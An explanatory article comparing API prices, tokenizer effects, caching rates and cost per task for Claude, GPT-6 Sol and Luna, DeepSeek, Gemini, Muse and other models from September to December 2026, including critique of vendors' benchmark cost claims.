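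Anthropic's launch post *Claude Sonnet 5* uses "Sonnet-class" differently, to mean the Sonnet models themselves, which the company credits with introducing many developers to agents. A reader familiar with that usage could easily take VentureBeat's phrase as a claim about quality.

On 22 September, Anthropic's prices ranged from $1/$5 for Haiku 4.5 to $10/$50 for Fable 5.1, with Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 ($4/$20) in between. In its price list, Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple tasks, Sonnet for most production work and Opus for the most complex reasoning.

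### Sonnet's price history

For years, "Sonnet-class" would have meant $3/$15, which Anthropic charged for Sonnet 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.6. Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June 2026 at an introductory price of $2/$10, due to end on 31 August. Anthropic then made that price permanent instead of returning to $3/$15 as planned, and its documentation now lists it as the standard price. With the increase, GPT-6 Sol would have been a third cheaper than Sonnet 5.

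Sonnet 5 costs one-third less per token than Sonnet 4.6, but customers who switched saved less than that because Sonnet 5 splits the same text into more tokens.

### Why a token is not a fixed amount of text

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of words and parts of words. AI companies generally build their own vocabularies. A word that is one token in one vocabulary may be two or three in another, so a developer can send the same document to two models and pay for different numbers of tokens.

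Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 and says that it produces about 30% more tokens for the same text. Willison counted the tokens in several documents on Sonnet 4.6, which has the old tokenizer, and on Sonnet 5, which has the new one. The last column combines those counts with the price cut:

| Document | Sonnet 4.6 tokens | Sonnet 5 tokens | Increase | Change in cost at $2/$10 |
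|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,341 | 42% | −5% |
| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | 33% | −11% |
| The same, Mandarin Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | 1% | −33% |
| A large Python file | 44,014 | 56,113 | 27% | −15% |

Customers sending Chinese text got nearly the whole price cut, while those sending English got very little of it. At $3/$15, the English text would have cost 42% more than on Sonnet 4.6. In June, when Anthropic still planned to return to that price, Willison called the new tokenizer "effectively a 30% price increase".

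Sonnet 5 also did more work per task. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reported a cost of $2.29 per task on the Intelligence Index, more than the $1.97 for the larger Opus 4.8. The $2.29 figure assumed a price of $3/$15 per million input/output tokens. At the price customers pay, it would be about $1.53.

Sol and Sonnet 5 have the same price per token, but the same document may cost different amounts because their tokenizers can split it into different numbers of tokens. If Anthropic's tokenizer produced 20% more tokens than OpenAI's for a document, sending it to Sonnet 5 would cost as much as sending it to Sol at $2.40 per million input tokens.

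In Willison's tests, a nine-word request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle came to 40 input tokens on Google's Gemini 4 models and 27 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These counts may include formatting tokens that each company adds, so the gap could be much narrower, or even reversed, on a long document. Developers can compare models more reliably by counting the tokens each one uses for a sample of their real work.

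A request that uses Anthropic's browser tools includes about 6,600 input tokens of tool definitions and instructions in addition to the developer's own text. On Sonnet 5, these tokens cost 1.3 cents if they aren't cached.

### Sonnet's other rates

Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol also have the same caching rates, at $2.50 per million tokens for a standard cache write and $0.20 for cached input. Anthropic's standard write lasts five minutes, while OpenAI's lasts at least 30. Anthropic also sells a one-hour write for $4.

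Sonnet 5's shorter cache lifetime raises the cost when a person takes more than five minutes to reply. If a program caches 100,000 tokens on GPT-6 Sol and reads them ten minutes later, the write and read cost $0.27 in total. On Sonnet 5, the five-minute cache has expired by then, so the program has to write the text again, which brings the total to $0.50. Using the one-hour cache write instead lowers it to $0.42.

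Sonnet 5 is cheaper than Sol for very long prompts because Anthropic charges the same rates for prompts of any length up to a million tokens, while OpenAI charges higher rates above 272,000. A request with 280,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs about $1.20 on Sol and $0.61 on Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released after GPT-6 Sol, also costs $2/$10, with cache writes at $2.50. Its cached input costs $0.10, half as much as Sonnet 5's. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same four rates as Sonnet 5.5, so the newest Sol and the newest Sonnet still cost the same.

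### Rival prices on 22 September

Franzen collected prices from the companies' own pages on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The table gives a selection in Franzen's order, by input price plus output price:

| Model | Company | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor | Meta | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 |
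| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak hours | DeepSeek | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, introductory | Google | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Grok 4.7, prompts up to 200,000 tokens | xAI | $2.00 | $6.00 |
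| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $20.00 |

In November, Anthropic's price list and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* still gave the same prices for Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Franzen also listed DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $0.66/$1.98 off-peak, but that price was probably out of date. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported that from 14 September DeepSeek would send V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash and bill them at Flash rates.

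GPT-6 Sol was cheap compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's larger models but not with the rest of the market. Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8-Max charged the same as Sol for input, but Sol's output cost 67% more than theirs and more than twice as much as output from GLM-5.3 or Muse Spark 1.3. Sol's launch did greatly reduce Grok's price advantage over OpenAI. xAI had released Grok 4.7 the day before, at half of GPT-5.6 Sol's input price and less than a third of its output price.

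Luna tied with Muse Spark Contributor for the lowest input price in the table, but Muse Spark Contributor and MiMo-V2.6-Flash both had lower output prices. OpenAI had sold cheaper models before. Willison lists two from 2025, GPT-4.1 Nano at $0.10/$0.40 and GPT-5 Nano at $0.05/$0.40, and describes GPT-4.1 Nano as far weaker than Luna.

### How the mix of tokens changes the ranking

Adding the input and output prices gives the cost of a job with a million tokens of each, but few real jobs are so evenly balanced. By that measure, MiMo-V2.6-Flash at $0.42 is 30% cheaper than Luna at $0.60. For a job with *r* input tokens per output token, the cost per million output tokens, including the input that goes with them, is:

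Luna: 0.10*r* + 0.50

MiMo-V2.6-Flash: 0.14*r* + 0.28

The two are equal when 0.04*r* = 0.22, so *r* = 5.5. Luna is cheaper if a job has more than 5.5 times as much input as output:

| Input tokens per output token | GPT-6 Luna | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60 | $0.42 |
| 3 | $0.80 | $0.70 |
| 5.5 | $1.05 | $1.05 |
| 10 | $1.50 | $1.68 |
| 100 | $10.50 | $14.28 |

The million documents priced earlier had ten input tokens for every output token. Assuming the same token counts on both models, they would cost $300 on Luna and $336 on MiMo. If each document also used 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens, which count as output, the ratio would fall below two and MiMo would be cheaper, at $616 against $800 for Luna.

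A blended price replaces the equal split with a more realistic mix. Artificial Analysis's blended figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are both consistent with a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. For GPT-6 Sol, that mix gives:

0.7 × $0.20 + 0.2 × $2 + 0.1 × $10 = $1.54 per million tokens

The agent session priced earlier had even more cached input and only 2% output. The table compares all three measures, again assuming equal token counts. xAI and DeepSeek list no separate price for cache writes, so the session cost for their models uses the ordinary input price for those tokens.

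| Model | Input price plus output price | Blended price per million tokens | Agent session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.60 | $0.077 | $0.062 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.75 | $0.092 | $0.059 |
| Grok 4.7 | $8.00 | $1.35 | $1.54 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $12.00 | $1.54 | $1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $24.00 | $2.94 | $2.11 |

Sol costs more than Grok on the first two measures but 20% less in the agent session, because Grok's cached-input rate of $0.50 is two and a half times Sol's. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 kept Grok 4.5's headline price of $2/$6 but raised the cached rate from $0.30 to $0.50. Grok 4.7 kept the higher rate.

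DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs more than Luna for both ordinary input and output. The agent session is still slightly cheaper on DeepSeek during off-peak hours, because cached input then costs $0.003 per million tokens (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*), compared with $0.01 on Luna.

Opus 5.5's standard input and output prices are twice Sol's, but the agent session costs only 71% more. With this release, Anthropic lowered Opus's cached-input rate from $0.50 to $0.20, the same as Sol's. It cut Opus's standard token prices by 20%. Anthropic claims that typical workloads cost about 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, partly because the new model uses fewer tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*).

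### Off-peak hours, temporary discounts and data sharing

DeepSeek's price depends on the time of day. In early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defined peak hours as 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday, and set off-peak rates at half the peak rates. The peak hours are office hours in Beijing but nighttime in New York, so an American company working during the day pays the off-peak rate. A company in Berlin pays the peak rate for much of the morning. A program can delay non-urgent jobs until off-peak hours.

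Luna undercut DeepSeek partly because DeepSeek had sharply raised its prices when it introduced peak pricing. Until 16 August, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million output tokens for V4-Flash, little more than half Luna's later price. Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reported that this would rise to $1.32 in peak hours and $0.66 at other times. Rates fell slightly with V4.1-Flash in September, but its output still cost more than twice what V4-Flash's had in early August.

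DeepSeek's own price isn't always the lowest, because other companies can host its open-weight models. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) recorded V4.1-Flash at $0.03/$0.20 on the AI model marketplace OpenRouter on 24 November, well below Luna's price, and at $0.15/$0.60 two days later. The change probably reflects different hosts' offers more than decisions by DeepSeek. A developer can take advantage of such a low price but shouldn't base a year's budget on it.

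Google has discounted Gemini 3.8 Flash to $0.75/$3.75 until 31 December 2026. From 1 January, the model will cost $1.50/$7.50, and its input price will rise from 38% of Sol's to 75%. Google Cloud provides the discount by returning half of a customer's net spending on the model as credits.

Meta charges less for the Contributor version of Muse Spark because customers who choose it let Meta use their data "to improve our products", as Willison explains. The input price falls from $1.25 to $0.10 and the output price from $4.25 to $0.20. The million documents would cost $3,350 on the ordinary version and $240 on the Contributor version.

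Luna would do the same job for $300, so a company choosing between Luna and Muse Spark Contributor would save only $60 by sharing a million documents with Meta. That may be fine for public web pages, but it would be a poor trade for contracts or customers' emails, even if the company had permission to share them. Google offers a free tier for some models and lists not using customers' content to improve its products as a benefit of its paid tier.

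### Prices by December

Sol and Luna kept their prices through the autumn while several rivals moved closer to them. The table gives the latest prices from late October to early December, using the newest model in each line:

| Model | 22 September | December |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10/$0.50 | $0.10/$0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, then 5.5 | $1/$5 | $0.10/$0.50 |
| Muse Ember | Not on sale | $0.10/$0.50 |
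| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15/$0.60 | $0.15/$0.60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75/$3.75 | $0.75/$3.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, then GPT-6.1 Terra | $2/$12 | $1/$5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Not on sale | $1.50/$7.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol, then GPT-6.2 Sol | $2/$10 | $2/$10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, then 5.5 | $2/$10 | $2/$10 |
| Kimi K3, then K3.1 Pro | $3/$15 | $2/$10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Not on sale | $3/$15 |
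| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | $4/$20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Not on sale | $4/$20 |

In November, four companies sold models at $2/$10. Google had launched Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at that rate but doubled it on 1 December, so developers who chose either model because it matched Sol's price now pay twice as much. Google also plans to start charging for cache writes on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon on 12 January 2027, at 1.25 times the ordinary input price, the same multiple that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their standard cache writes.

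At the cheap end, Anthropic cut Haiku's price by 90% to match Luna exactly, and Meta introduced Muse Ember at the same price in November. The match holds only for shorter prompts. Haiku's rates are five times as high for prompts over 100,000 tokens, and Ember's are three times as high above 200,000. Luna's long-context rates apply only above 272,000. For a request with no cached input and 1,000 output tokens, the cost in cents is:

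| Prompt length in tokens | GPT-6 Luna | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 150,000 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 7.75 |
| 250,000 | 2.55 | 7.65 | 12.75 |
| 300,000 | 6.08 | 9.15 | 15.25 |

For summarizing short messages, the three prices are effectively identical, apart from differences between tokenizers. For documents of 250,000 tokens, Luna costs a third as much as Ember and a fifth as much as Haiku. Ember is the cheapest when a program rereads a lot of cached text in prompts below 200,000 tokens, because its cached input costs $0.004 per million tokens, compared with $0.01 for the other two.

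## Cost per task against rival models

OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 on business workflows at 9% of the cost per task. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the same day, and Sol did about as well as that model on similar work at 40% of the cost. The size of the saving depends heavily on which Claude model and effort setting are compared.

### OpenAI's comparisons with Claude

*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* gives the figures that OpenAI put forward:

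| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Sol | Claude model | Sol's cost per task as a share of Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows across 47 tools | Xhigh effort, higher score | Opus 5, max effort | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long pieces of professional work | Max effort, 56.4% | Opus 5, its highest score | 40% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Write software in real codebases | Max effort, 68.8% | Fable 5, its highest score, 69.9% | About 20% |
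| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Operate a computer | Xhigh effort, 60.5% | Opus 5, medium effort, 60.3% | About 20% |

Sol scored higher than Claude on three of the tests and slightly lower on DeepSWE. OpenAI said that Sol matched Fable 5.1 at xhigh effort on FrontierCode for much less money.

Part of each saving comes from Sol's lower prices. Its rates for input, cached input and output are each 40% of Opus 5's, so Sol would cost 40% as much if both models used the same number of tokens. OpenAI reported this ratio for Agents' Last Exam. On AutomationBench, where Sol cost 9% as much as Opus 5, Opus 5 must have used more than four times as many tokens. On OSWorld it must have used about twice as many, even though Opus 5 ran at medium effort and Sol at xhigh.

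The DeepSWE saving also matches the price list, assuming Fable 5 had the same $10/$50 rates as Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 had already been on sale for three weeks, and its cached input costs 75% less than Fable 5's. In the agent session priced earlier, Sol would cost 80% less than Fable 5 and 74% less than Fable 5.1.

### Opus 5 or Opus 5.5

Digital Matters criticized OpenAI for comparing Sol with Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5, which had come out 90 minutes earlier. OpenAI could hardly have rerun its tests in that time, but the comparison was already out of date for developers choosing a model that afternoon.

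Some coverage also repeated the claim without its details. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that Sol outperformed Opus 5 "at just 9% of its cost" but did not name the benchmark or either model's effort setting. Gangwar added that the comparison with Opus 5.5 "remains to be seen".

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the new model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Anthropic advertised a 40% saving over Opus 5, but the 20% cut in token prices explains only part of it. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) attributes most of the rest to Anthropic lowering the default effort setting from high to medium.

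At medium effort, Opus 5.5 matched Opus 5's maximum-effort score on the Intelligence Index for a little over a fifth of the cost. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 cost more than Opus 5 because it used about 119,000 tokens per task, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5.

These figures allow a rough correction to OpenAI's AutomationBench claim. Sol cost $0.27 a task in Zapier's results. If that is 9% of Opus 5's cost, Opus 5 cost about $3.00 a task. If Opus 5.5 at medium effort could do the same work for 22% of that, or about $0.66, Sol would cost 41% as much as Opus 5.5.

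Artificial Analysis found almost the same ratio in its launch-day tests, where Sol matched Opus 5.5 on business workflows at 40% of the cost. OpenAI's 9% figure was therefore probably accurate for the models and settings it chose, but most of the saving disappears when Sol is compared with the newer Opus at its default setting.

In the other two comparisons with Opus 5, Opus 5.5's 20% price cut alone would raise Sol's cost from 40% to 50% of Opus's on Agents' Last Exam, and from about 20% to 25% on OSWorld. Cheaper cached input would narrow the gap further, and Opus 5.5 might also score higher than Opus 5.

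### How effort changes the comparison

The Intelligence Index covers a wider range of work than any of OpenAI's four tests. In Artificial Analysis's launch-day results, Sol scored 47.5 points at maximum effort and cost $1.06 a task, while Opus 5.5 scored 51.2 points at its default setting and cost $1.34. The table uses Artificial Analysis's slightly later figures for Sol. For Opus at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives a score of 58 and a cost of $5.98.

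| Model and effort, index 4.3 | Score | Cost per task | GPT-6 Sol's cost as a share of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, max | 48 | $1.05 | 100% |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 51 | $1.34 | 78% |
| Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $5.98 | 18% |

Sol costs 82% less per task than Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, but only 22% less than Opus 5.5 at medium effort. Opus costs about four and a half times as much at maximum effort as at medium and scores seven points higher. A company can make its own model look cheaper by comparing it with a rival at maximum effort, where the last few points cost the most.

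A cost comparison is more useful when each model runs at the cheapest setting that reaches the quality a job needs. Running both at medium effort wouldn't ensure equal quality, because each company decides what its settings mean. OpenAI's OSWorld comparison came close to matching quality, since the two scores were only 0.2 points apart.

By that method, GPT-6 Sol was not an option for a developer who needed 51 points, because it scored only 48 at maximum effort. Opus 5.5 could reach 51 for $1.34 per task. Opus's token prices are twice Sol's, but at medium effort it used few enough tokens to cost only about 28% more per task than Sol at maximum effort.

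The averages also don't show how results varied by type of work. Sol matched Opus 5.5 on business workflows but scored 43.9% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 52.5% for Opus. Sol was the better buy for a company automating its sales records, but a team that wanted an agent to maintain its servers had a reason to pay for Opus.

GPT-6.1 Sol made that advice out of date after a week. It scored about 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 12 points more than GPT-6 Sol and above Opus 5.5 at medium effort. It also scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, slightly more than Opus at medium effort, and cost $0.72 per task, 46% less than Opus.

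### The cost of failed attempts

Cost per task includes failures, which a developer usually has to deal with. *GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Popular AI, 2026) reports coding tests by AI Coding Daily in which Sol averaged $0.21 per prompt and Opus 5.5, at medium effort, averaged $0.56. Opus scored higher and finished faster.

Popular AI points out that three Sol attempts would cost more than one Opus attempt. The two cost the same at about 2.7 Sol attempts (0.56 ÷ 0.21). On API charges alone, Sol is cheaper per successful task if it succeeds more than about 38% as often as Opus.

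Someone may also have to check each attempt, and that can cost far more than the tokens:

cost per accepted change = (API cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

If a programmer whose time costs $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, an attempt costs $5.21 with Sol and $5.56 with Opus. Sol would then have to succeed at least 94% as often as Opus to be the cheaper choice. If an automatic test can reject bad attempts at almost no cost, that threshold falls back towards 38%.

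Very long prompts also reduce or erase Sol's price advantage over Opus 5.5, because OpenAI charges higher rates for long contexts and Anthropic does not. Popular AI calculates that a request with 900,000 new input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $3.90 on Sol and $4.00 on Opus. If all the input comes from the cache, the request costs $0.66 on Sol and $0.58 on Opus, excluding the cost of the original cache write.

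### Sonnet at the same token price

Because GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 have the same token rates, any difference in their cost per task must come mainly from how many tokens they use and how much of their input they can read from the cache.

GPT-6 Sol scored about ten points higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on the Intelligence Index. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis as saying that Sonnet 5.5 gained 18 points over Sonnet 5 at maximum effort, which puts Sonnet 5 at about 38. GPT-6 Luna scored 37, at a twentieth of Sonnet's token price.

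The closest cost comparison is from the summer. Sonnet 5 cost about $1.53 per task on the Intelligence Index, after adjusting for the price customers pay. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task in early July, when its list price was $5/$30. At GPT-6 Sol's rates, the same GPT-5.6 Sol tokens would have cost $0.35 to $0.42. Adding about 5% for GPT-6 Sol's higher token use gives an estimated $0.36 to $0.44 per task for GPT-6 Sol.

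On that estimate, Sonnet 5 cost roughly four times as much per task as GPT-6 Sol would have, at the same price per token. The estimate is rough because Artificial Analysis may have changed its tests or its averaging between the two measurements, but only a very large error would make the costs equal.

Sonnet 5.5 is a much stronger model, and at maximum effort it beat GPT-6.1 Sol by four points on version 4.3 of the index. It also used more output tokens per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had measured, including Opus 5.5, which used about 119,000. At $10 per million tokens, Sonnet 5.5's output alone would therefore cost at least $1.19 a task.

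GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 a task in total, with the same four token prices. Sonnet 5.5 therefore cost at least 65% more per task before counting its input, and probably more than twice as much in total. A developer who needs the extra four points may still find Sonnet 5.5 good value, especially since Opus 5.5 cost $5.98 a task and scored two points higher.

### Luna and the cheapest rivals

GPT-6 Luna's $0.07 per task comes from version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, while the main results for its newer rivals come from version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October. On version 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36 and the latest DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32, both at maximum effort. Luna scored 37 on the earlier tests, so these scores can't show whether either model is better than Luna.

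Muse Ember, which Meta released in November, also scored 36 on version 5. It cost a third as much per task as Haiku 5.5, according to a link to the Ember results in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Ember and Haiku have the same list price, so the difference must come from their caching and long-prompt rates or from token use.

Token prices can at least show how efficient a rival would have to be to cost less than Luna:

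- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs about 5% less than Luna in the agent session priced earlier, during off-peak hours. For work with that mix of tokens, it would be cheaper if it used no more than 5% more tokens than Luna. In peak hours it would have to use about half as many.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash charges 7.5 times as much as Luna for both new input and output, even with Google's temporary discount. For a job without cached input, it would have to use less than 14% as many tokens.
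- The ordinary version of Muse Spark 1.3 charges 12.5 times as much as Luna for input and 8.5 times as much for output. It would need to use less than about a tenth as many tokens, depending on the mix.
- Muse Spark Contributor charges the same as Luna for input and 60% less for output, so it could use somewhat more tokens and still cost less, for customers who accept its data-sharing terms.

Gemini and ordinary Muse Spark are therefore unlikely to beat Luna on cost per task, though either could be worth the money if its answers were better. DeepSeek and Muse Spark Contributor are close enough to Luna in price that a developer would have to test them on a sample of real work to compare their cost per task.

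### Sol and its rivals in November and December

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index put much more weight on agents that write code and carry out scientific research. Artificial Analysis found that effort settings made more difference on the new tests:

| Model and effort, index 5, October | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |
| Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | Not given | $13.04 |
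| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |

GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort cost about an eighth as much as Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. It cost 30% more than Opus at low effort but scored 20 points higher.

The new tests also changed Sol's position against Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same token price. Kimi scored 55 on version 4.3, three points more than GPT-6.1 Sol. On version 5 it scored 46, nine points less. Kimi scored 34% on the new scientific research test, compared with Sol's 58%, but it had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. A developer who mainly needs an agent for command-line work could still reasonably prefer Kimi.

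GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 in November, compared with 59 for Opus 5.5 and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at their highest settings. At about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's cost, a task on GPT-6.2 Sol would cost roughly $0.94, less than a tenth of what Opus 5.5 cost at maximum effort in October.

OpenAI's models then made up most of the cost frontier, and Artificial Analysis found that the only others on it were from Anthropic and Meta. Gemini 4 Carbon wasn't on the frontier, although its token price at the time was the same as Sol's. Only GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Carbon, so at least one of them must have matched Carbon's score at a lower cost per task. Astra's token prices were four times Carbon's.

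Sol's cost advantage over Carbon grew on 1 December, when Google doubled Carbon's token prices.
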